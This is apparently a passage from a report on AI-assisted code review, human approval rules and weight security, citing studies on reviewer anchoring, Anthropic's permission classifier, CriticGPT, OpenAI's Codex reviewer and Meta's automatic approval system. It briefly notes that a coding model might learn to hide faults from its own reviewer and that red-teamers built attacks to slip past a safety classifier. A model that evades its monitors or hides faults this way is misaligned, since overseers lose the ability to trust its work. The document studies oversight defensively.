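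Of those firms, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. The study shows that waits can grow by more than half in a group of firms where most have such tools, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers cause delay, because it measured the effect of agents that write code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise conclude that human bottlenecks hold back much of the gain from faster coding.

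Reviewers at the Jellyfish firms seem to have responded differently from those at the company He and colleagues studied. They wrote 38.6% more comments per change, and the number of reported bugs did not change significantly. Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. The other company's target of more merged changes may also have mattered, since it gave everyone a reason to approve quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of thinner review in another set of changes. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, even though people still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI involvement. A laboratory that checked only whether a second person had approved each change would have missed that decline.

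Hiring more reviewers may not clear the queue quickly. In the Jellyfish data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. That familiarity matters more under a two-person rule, because the second reviewer must also recognise unauthorised changes.

### When a finding adds a round and when it removes one

The model saves a round of human review only if it finds every fault that would have made the second reviewer return the change, and the author fixes those faults before that reviewer starts. If the model finds two of three such faults, the reviewer still returns the change for the third.

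Suppose the reviewer would object to *k* faults, and the model finds each one with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding the review round is then *c*^*k*. A model that finds 70% of such faults would avoid the round 70% of the time when there is one fault, but only about 34% of the time when there are three. The model is therefore more likely to avoid a round on small changes, which tend to contain fewer faults.

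A bot's benefit also depends on how many rounds of comments there are to save. Before Beko introduced its bot, colleagues left an average of 0.31 comments per change, so at most 31% of changes had any written comment from a person. Even a perfect bot could not have saved a round of written comments on the rest. Beko's bot left an average of 3.65 comments per change, and authors did not act on about 26% of them, so they read and dismissed roughly one comment per change. When a team already approves most changes without comment, a model that comments often can add work to many changes but save a round on only a few.

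Repeated reviews can make this worse. Beko's bot reviewed the code again after every fix, and one developer complained that the later comments were often redundant. If half of these repeat reviews led to another fix, a developer would make an average of two fixes for every one the first review called for. A team can reduce the repetition by having the model check only whether the latest edit solved the problem, but the model may then miss a new fault elsewhere.

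The timing of the model's comments matters most under a strict two-person rule. The rule has to tie each approval to an exact version of the code, or an author could get harmless code approved and then alter it. If the model's comments reveal a fault after the second reviewer has approved the change, the repaired version needs a new approval and goes back into the queue. A laboratory can avoid many of these extra rounds by sending the change to the reviewer only after the model has finished, which usually takes minutes.

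Some added rounds are worth the delay, because the model may find a real fault that the second reviewer would have missed. Repairing it takes extra time but makes the code safer. Closing time includes this delay along with those caused by false alarms, and does not distinguish between them. A survey of Beko's developers gives a hint of how often the bot found faults that reviewers would have missed. Asked how many of the bot's findings they could have made themselves, on a scale from one (none) to five (all), 16 of the 22 answered two or three.

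## Experiments on reviewers who work from a model's findings

Unlike the comment counts at Beko, an experiment can show whether people review code less carefully after a bot has reviewed it, because the researchers plant the faults and know what there was to find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran one for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Developers who started from a model's findings tended to look where those findings pointed. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

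### Reviews with and without GPT-4's list

The study covers 72 reviews by 29 people, of whom 28 were working developers and one was a former developer who had gone back to university. They had been programming for 11.4 years on average, and most had reviewed code before. Each reviewed up to three small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a number converter or a tic-tac-toe game.

The researchers planted 48 faults across the Java and Python versions of six programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest made it behave wrongly. One of the latter made the number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16. The researchers left out faults that would crash a program, since those are too easy to spot.

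The researchers planned for each participant to review one program unaided, one with a list of findings from GPT-4, and one with a complete list of the planted faults. They wrote the complete list themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told participants that it was generated automatically. This list stood in for a future tool that finds every planted fault. Participants who received a list could keep, reword or delete its entries and add their own.

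| Result | No list | GPT-4's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on the list supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Findings in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | usually all |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

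Reviewers thought most of GPT-4's findings were valid and kept 89% of them on average. But its findings beyond the planted faults were often trivial. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2, the extra problems found by unaided reviewers 1.8, and GPT-4's extra findings 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, though they seldom differed by two points. One of GPT-4's low-rated findings suggested adding comments to code that was already clear. Final reviews that started from GPT-4's list averaged 28 sentences, against 16 for unaided reviews, so the author of a change would have more to read and answer.

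The results give no sign that a list speeds reviewers up, but they don't prove that it slows them down, because the differences in time could be due to chance and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as errors. Even a correct list took time to check. Participants with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while unaided reviewers spent 12 minutes writing theirs.

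Reviewers' confidence did not differ significantly either. This is mildly reassuring, because a list that made reviewers more confident without helping them find more serious faults would make their approval misleading.

### Where the reviewers looked

GPT-4's list contained 42% of the planted faults on average, but reviewers who were given it reported only about half of the faults, the same as reviewers who started without a list. If an unaided reviewer finds 50% of faults and GPT-4 independently finds 42%, together they should find 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). The reviewers added about 8 percentage points to GPT-4's list, while an independent search would have added 29. This comparison is rough because it mixes means with medians.

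Reviewers may have searched less outside the list, which would be anchoring, or GPT-4 may have caught mostly the faults that people catch anyway, leaving less to add. The lines reviewers commented on suggest anchoring was at least part of the reason. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with a list as without, but their choices overlapped more when they had one. Together, reviewers with GPT-4's list covered 23% fewer distinct lines than unaided ones. On the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's list raised three.

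When a laboratory requires two human reviewers, a second unaided reviewer will probably look in some places that the first one skipped. If both work from the same list of a model's findings, the second reviewer adds less.

Tufano and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small. In their regression, reviewers given GPT-4's list had almost the same odds of reporting a planted fault as unaided reviewers, but the standard error allows for anything from half those odds to double. A reviewer who finds half the faults unaided might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds with the list. The participants also didn't know the programs. The planted faults were ordinary mistakes, and a reviewer looking for deliberate abuse might use a list differently.

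GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind the models available in late 2026. A newer model would presumably supply a better list, so the results with the complete list are the best guide to what would happen now. The complete list solved the problem of missed faults, at least for the planted ones, but it saved no time, probably because participants had to check each entry. After months with a reliable tool, they might check less and finish sooner, but they would then rely less on their own judgement.

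No one appears to have directly replicated the 2024 experiment with a newer model, though OpenAI has tested teams of people and CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise code. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper on testing review agents, still cited the experiment as its controlled evidence on how such reviews affect people. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) used ChatGPT-4 again and compared its findings with 739 comments that people had left on 240 changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many edits but spotted only 10% of the issues that people had raised. A reviewer who looked only at the code that ChatGPT flagged would have missed most of what colleagues noticed. The paper recommends using the model as an extra check in addition to human review and advises against using it to save time.

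### A colleague's comment as a reminder

Comments from colleagues could distract a reviewer in the same way, since most review tools show them to everyone immediately. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this in *Primers or Reminders?* with 85 developers, who each reviewed one short Java change online. Every change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other matching bug and to distract them from the third.

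| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input value, which reviewers rarely check for | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing input value | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Unusual case in the logic, which reviewers usually check for | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Unusual case in the logic | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

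Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. A comment about a neglected type of bug made people far more likely to find another bug of that type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as helpful reminders and that there is no reason to hide them.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker than the evidence that they help. In both changes, people who saw the comment found the bug of a different type somewhat less often. Overall, 63% found it with the comment and 71% without. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real distraction that a sample of 85 people is too small to confirm. The researchers argue that even a much larger sample would probably have shown only a trivial effect. However, the drop was 15 percentage points in the change with missing input values, which would not be trivial if it held up.

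In both experiments, reviewers followed up on the comments they saw, and there was no significant drop in the number of serious faults they caught. The results differ on whether reviewers neglect the rest of the code, possibly because the number of comments differed. A reviewer who sees one comment can tell that most of the change is unexamined, whereas a list of nine findings can look like a finished review. Spadini and colleagues also measured which bugs reviewers found and did not compare where they looked.

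The strong effect of the reminder suggests that reviewers could use a model with less risk of anchoring if it listed the kinds of fault to check for without marking any lines. For code near model weights, it might remind the reviewer to check whether any function can return individual weights. Neither experiment tested this, and a reminder might draw attention away from other kinds of fault.

Comments from a model may also change how willing people are to object. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described being able to tell an author that the AI was complaining about the code and "it's not me". That could help a junior reviewer who hesitates to challenge a senior colleague.

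### Approving one command at a time

People can also stop judging carefully because they have too much to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers whom the company hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

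Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The other numbers in this table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. People refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least when the classifier missed something. Their attention also faded during a session, with refusals of dangerous commands falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

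Approving a command is a different task from reviewing code. A permission prompt interrupts the user's own work, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and covers one step of a task the user requested. A code reviewer receives a complete change by somebody else, usually with an explanation, and is supposed to look for problems. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code's users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval, which suggests that the form of the request matters. Users may have rejected many of those plans only because they wanted something else, but they evidently read plans more critically than prompts.

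The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own code was not at risk. They did not see a model's findings, so the experiment measured vigilance and not anchoring. For these reasons, 13.6% is not an estimate of how much malicious code a second reviewer would catch.

However, code review can come to resemble command approval. An engineer who approves dozens of small changes a day, each with a note that a model found no problems, is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers. The reviewers in the GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, spent around 40 minutes or more on each program.

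Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it measures the classifier's recall but not its precision, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In a post about the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

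### A risk score that decides how many people look

Researchers have tested reducing human checks on a much larger scale in breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each scan, in case one misses a cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or to one with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which made up roughly a tenth.

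The AI group had 44.2% fewer readings, yet radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, without a significant rise in false alarms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers diagnosed after a screening had missed them or before the next one was due. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This result ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with AI support, the limit the trial had set, but did not show that AI support reduced these later cancers.

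MASAI is the nearest medical equivalent to risk-based approval, and it shows that good results do not always require a second human check on every case. It does not support automatic approval, because a radiologist still read every scan. It also cannot isolate the effect of the risk score, because the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans and radiologists had instructions to call back women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

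The comparison with code works best for honest mistakes, because a malicious engineer, unlike a tumour, can try to make a theft look routine. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to get past Anthropic's command classifier. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier and cut its miss rate on those tests from 12% to 7%, but a real attacker could keep looking for attacks that still work. A leak of model weights may also never be discovered, whereas doctors learn about many missed cancers within two years because the patients fall ill.

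### Judging the code before seeing the findings

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before seeing the model's findings. MASAI used a partial version of this. The software hid its marks on the scan until radiologists turned them on, which they were supposed to do at the end of the reading. However, they could see the overall risk score from the start, and it could have influenced them.

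Much of the evidence for this remedy comes from radiology. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites an experiment in which even the most experienced mammogram readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. Human readers can also influence each other. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study of British screening, found that pairs of readers agreed more often when the more experienced one had read the scan first. It found no harm to the service's results, so a lack of independence does not always lead to visible errors.

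*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, so a model can add to independent human judgements. But the trial added the AI as a third reader as well as hiding its result from the radiologists, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from hiding it.

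Telling people to be sceptical is probably not enough. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure cryptographic function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame their reliance on it. No experiment appears to have directly compared code reviewers who see a model's findings before judging the code with those who see them afterwards.

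Reviewers who make their own judgment first give up any time they would save by starting from the model's findings. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time for a scan from 21 seconds to 13, and readers raised fewer false alarms. But they also caught 7% fewer of the cancers, so they may have saved some of that time by searching less thoroughly.

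Code reviewers may not save any time by starting from a model's list instead of judging the code first. In the GPT-4 experiment, unaided reviews took 42 minutes on average, and reviews that started from GPT-4's list took 56. If reading the list after judging the code adds the same 14 minutes, that review also takes 56 minutes. These figures are rough because the differences in time were not statistically significant.

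Hiding the findings from the author as well could have a much larger effect on approval latency, because the author could not fix anything before the second reviewer started and might lose the chance to avoid a whole round of review. In the earlier example with three-hour queues, that round adds a net 2 hours 50 minutes. A laboratory can avoid this delay by giving the findings to the author immediately and withholding them from the reviewer. The author repairs the change while it waits in the queue, and the reviewer reads the repaired version without a list of findings. Reviewers may still relax if they know that a model has already checked the code.

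The review tool also has to save the reviewer's first judgement before it shows the model's list. Otherwise a hurried reviewer could copy from the list. A reviewer could still enter an empty judgement to see the list, so somebody would need to check the saved judgements from time to time. Those records would also let the laboratory count the faults that the person and the model each found alone, which is hard to do when reviewers edit a model's list.

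Hiding comments has other drawbacks. Spadini and colleagues considered hiding reviewers' comments from each other, but expected that people would duplicate work and share less knowledge. Developers may also dislike reading the code before they see the AI review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* reports that developers at WirelessCar generally preferred an AI review at the start to the on-demand interaction they also tried. A laboratory could impose the stricter order only on changes that affect access to model weights. Another 14 minutes of reading is only about 1% of RAND's 24-hour hold on changes to the weight interface.

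## OpenAI's code reviewers, from CriticGPT to Codex

Many of the findings in the GPT-4 experiment were trivial, which made the extra reading harder to justify. OpenAI has been trying to build a better reviewer since at least 2024. Its first attempt, CriticGPT, was made to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, not to approve code changes. Those ratings feed into ChatGPT's training, so a rater who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it.

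### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on code with known bugs. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors could run an existing critic model on the altered code, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed in at least one of three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its scores guided CriticGPT's training.

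Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable. A contractor who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique identifies it, but may struggle to judge an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code. Contractors agreed with each other less when ranking critiques of unaltered code.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques, spending around 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters who didn't know which critiques came from people preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63% of cases when the bug was ChatGPT's own mistake, and in more than 80% when a contractor had planted it. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and ChatGPT's own mistakes in the test were easier for people to find because a person had already caught each of them.

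CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people made fewer comments, and they believe some human reviewers could have beaten the models.

Other contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty objections than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone.

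Tufano and colleagues found no such gain in thoroughness, probably because GPT-4 caught fewer faults than their reviewers did, whereas CriticGPT outperformed the people it was helping. In both experiments people added few findings to the model's list, which is consistent with anchoring. The contractors improved precision by removing false findings, but a second reviewer who mostly removes findings will seldom catch what the first one missed.

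A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged. Still, it suggests that a second person working alone misses problems that a critique would reveal.

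McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how much of the code CriticGPT criticised. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. With a larger bonus, CriticGPT caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance was best. They tested CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of code, without access to a wider codebase.

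### The Codex reviewer and its access to the repository

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's next reviewer, which had to work on real code changes and is part of Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the 2025 team considered unsuitable for everyday use.

Most earlier tools gave the model only the edited lines and perhaps some code around them. This makes review fast, but some faults aren't visible in that code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a one-line edit that renames a notification. The code still compiles, but programs listening for the old name stop receiving the notification. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for code that depends on the old name. If it can also run code, it can test a suspected fault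 before reporting it.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 both kinds of access and found that it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. People judged the comments on recent edits to popular open-source projects, a task that even experienced engineers found difficult. In a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls thinking several times that a Codex comment on their own code was wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right.

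### Why a reviewer that finds less can save more time

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They argue that engineers bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is in principle. In their formula, a finding is worth reporting if this quantity is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

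The last term covers harm beyond the time spent checking, such as an author "fixing" code that was right.

Suppose 100 changes contain ten serious faults. A thorough reviewer finds nine but raises 90 false alarms, while a selective one finds six and raises two false alarms. Each comment takes 15 minutes to check, and a fault that nobody catches in review takes five hours to repair later. In this invented example, false alarms do no harm beyond the time spent checking them.

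| | Thorough reviewer | Selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 9% | 75% |
| Time spent checking comments | 24 h 45 min | 2 h |
| Later repair time avoided | 45 h | 30 h |
| Net time saved | 20 h 15 min | 28 h |

The selective reviewer saves nearly eight hours more than the thorough one, even though it misses four faults instead of one. The thorough reviewer's 91 additional comments take 22 hours 45 minutes to check and reveal three more faults. That is about 7 hours 35 minutes of checking per extra fault, which is more than the five hours lost when a fault is missed.

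The same checking time is worth spending on code that guards model weights. A laboratory should be willing to spend a day's work to find a fault that could let someone steal a model, because five hours of repairs can't undo the theft. It would also need the thorough setting for only a small part of its code. If two of the 100 changes touch the interface to the weights, the thorough reviewer would raise about two comments on them, which would take half an hour to check. OpenAI's reviewer allows this split because each repository or package can have its own instructions on how much to report.

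The thorough reviewer is better only if people keep checking its comments. Ten out of every 11 are false, so a busy engineer has good reason to start skipping them. If engineers check fewer than two thirds of the comments, chosen at random, they will find fewer than six faults on average, and the selective reviewer will be better for safety too. A laboratory that wants high recall near its weights therefore needs a way to keep people checking the comments, such as requiring a written answer to each one or giving the job to staff with time set aside for it.

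Specific instructions can raise recall with less noise. Srikanth reports a test, which included both rule violations and harmless edits, in which Codex caught 58.3% of the expected faults without a repository's custom rules and 98% with them. In OpenAI's own repositories, broad rules produced noise, and short rules for a particular part of the code worked better. However, the rules sit in a file in the repository, so an author who could edit that file without a second person's approval could weaken the review. The file would need the same two-person approval as the code it protects.

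### How often authors acted on a comment

By late 2025 the model was reviewing every change in OpenAI's internal repositories. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Because the overall rate was 52.7%, most of the comments were probably on human-written code.

These rates are only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or make a needless edit because that is quicker than arguing. The gap between 46% and 53% might mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about model-written code, or that people put less effort into code they didn't write.

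Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on human-written and model-written code, but another of their tests gives some reason to doubt this. They measured how many faults that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's codebase the reviewer could find with different amounts of computation. It found a large share even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it consistently found more of the faults in human-written code, and its results on model-written code fell faster as computation was reduced. The test could not include faults that people had never noticed.

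The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model might learn to avoid its own checks. The company watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful findings on human-written and model-written changes. This comparison is ambiguous, because findings on model-written changes would become rarer if the code improved or if the model got better at hiding faults in the code.

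OpenAI says the reviewer gives feedback without slowing teams down, but it has not published approval times from before and after it introduced the reviewer. The evidence so far shows that engineers find the comments useful, but not whether they get their changes approved sooner.

### Whether a person must still approve

OpenAI does not appear to have published a single company-wide answer. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes humans as "fully accountable for every line that ships". This is weaker than a two-person rule, because an author who merges a change alone can still be accountable for it.

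At least one OpenAI team has dropped the requirement for human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents and merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months. Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they raise no further objections. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and agents often merge their own changes, so approval is often automatic.

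Lopopolo justifies having so few barriers to merging by arguing that agents produce far more code than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until it gave most of that work to Codex as well. Lopopolo says the same approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without putting similar effort into tests and tools. The argument fails for code that could leak model weights, because a leak can't be corrected.

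Elsewhere OpenAI treats the model as an addition to human approval. In July 2026 Srikanth told Codex users that it was "still an additional reviewer" and that required approvals remained part of the hard enforcement. But this guidance is for customers, who decide which approvals to require. Srikanth also reported that the number of changes OpenAI makes each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, and that review can quickly become the bottleneck.

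The model can stop a merge. In *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview, 龙 writes that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said every change at OpenAI must pass an AI security scan. If the scan flags a security problem, software automatically blocks the merge. By contrast, Anthropic's reviewer could not overrule a person in early 2026.

If a model can only block changes, a second person must still approve them. The problems it misses do no direct harm to the two-person rule, but its false alarms are more disruptive because an author can't simply ignore them. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a separate security reviewer that automatically tests its findings before reporting them, to limit false alarms. In early internal use, the tool found a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers.

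Code approval may become more automated. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* named OpenAI among the companies describing ways to automate approval while still having humans review risky changes.

OpenAI already automates some approvals of an agent's actions, which is a different decision from approving a merge. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, a second agent can approve the action if it is low-risk, or if it is high-risk and the user has given enough authorisation. Like Claude Code's permission prompts, this doesn't involve a second person.

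The clearest statement on research systems is still OpenAI's 2024 multi-party rule, and the company has not said publicly whether an agent can now be one of the parties.

### Trusting a review with no findings

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review with no findings as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the model in this way, and warned that this reliance could remove healthy human scepticism. The company was tracking how many problems still got through, and the effect was not yet prominent. It also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but gave no figures. Both measures leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

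High precision may make over-reliance worse. Engineers learn that the reviewer's comments are usually right, and may conclude that the absence of comments is equally trustworthy. But that depends on recall, which they rarely get to observe. In the invented example, the selective reviewer leaves at least 92 changes without a comment. If each fault and each false alarm is in a different change, four of those 92 still contain a serious fault. A clean review therefore reduces the risk of a serious fault from one in ten to about one in 23, which is useful but doesn't justify the second reviewer skipping the code.

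Sottiaux expects models to take over the review of correctness and security, where he considers them already superhuman, and wants people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. A colleague needs to know both to recognise an unauthorised act. Sottiaux adds that this discussion needn't happen during code review and should ideally come before anyone writes the code. But an insider can agree on a harmless purpose with a colleague and then write something else. If only a model reads the code, no second person checks that it does what they agreed.

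## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta already merges many changes that no second person has read. In 2022 the company still insisted that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", while it worked to speed up review (Meta, 2022). It used a bot to remind the colleagues most likely to respond, which cut the average time changes waited for reviewers by 7%. Meta also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at changes, so that it would notice if they began approving code without reading it.

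AI agents have since added too much code for reminders to clear the review backlog. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Changes merged by people contained 105.9% more lines of code on average. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code for colleagues to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. A Reuters investigation in August 2026, summarised in SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), found that code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen by 220%.

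Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer and sends the rest to people.

### A risk score from code freezes

RADAR relies on the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Incidents include outages and serious problems with privacy, security or billing.

Meta first used risk scores to relax its code freezes, the periods around holidays and major events when it held back most changes to keep its services stable. Previously, experts had listed the files that were too important to change. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a test on past data, the experts' list held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the incidents. A statistical model that held back the same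 number of changes would have caught 60.8%.

That model used facts such as a change's size and the history of the files it touched. Its successor is a language model that reads the code, the title and the author's test plan. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* on 181,052 changes from 2023, with 305 incidents among them. By flagging the riskiest 10% of changes, it caught 42.3% of the incidents, compared with 27.9% for the statistical model then in use. During one sensitive period in 2024, Meta used the risk score to merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and it reported minimal impact on its services (Meta, 2025).

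But in a freeze the score only determined when a change could merge, and colleagues still had to review it. In RADAR a low score helps a change merge without human review, so the good results from freezes don't show that this use is safe.

### The route for an AI-written change

At Meta, an AI agent that proposes deleting an unused function may be part of RACER, a tool that carries out routine coding tasks from stored prompts called runbooks. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs checks on it and submits it.

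RADAR first checks the runbook's record. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. The runbook must also have produced a minimum number of merged changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas, and it limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day.

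A clean record is weak evidence of low risk unless it covers many changes, because incidents are rare. The 2023 test data had about one incident for every 600 changes (0.17%). A runbook no safer than average would have an 84% chance of making 100 changes without an incident and an 18% chance of making 1,000. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires.

Fixed rules then exclude certain kinds of code, including code that needs additional reviews. A change that passes these rules must also have a risk score below a set limit. For runbooks on an approved list, the limit is the 50th percentile, so the change must be among the safest half of all changes. For other AI sources, it is the 20th percentile. Each part of Meta can set its own limits, and one organisation effectively ignores the score for changes by bots and relies on the language model's review.

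In that review, a language model reads the code and sorts every edit into categories. It can approve the change only if it places every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change with any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, goes to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence, so readers can't assume that a score of 8 means an 80% chance that the code is safe.

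The change must also pass deterministic checks, such as builds and most automated tests, which give the same result each time they run on the same code. RADAR then waits for a set period before merging, during which a human reviewer can still reject the change. If nobody objects, the change merges, even if nobody has looked at it. RAND's 24-hour hold, by contrast, is in addition to approval by two people.

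Some bots apply a fixed rule instead of using a language model, for instance to update every use of an old function. Meta can approve such a bot once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the language model's review.

### The route for an engineer's change

Suppose an engineer adds a check for a missing value to an internal tool. RADAR requires the engineer to belong to a team with an on-call rota, and to have either a suitable job or more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change must be finished, no reviewer may have rejected it, and its automated tests must be in an acceptable state. RADAR also rejects changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain types of file.

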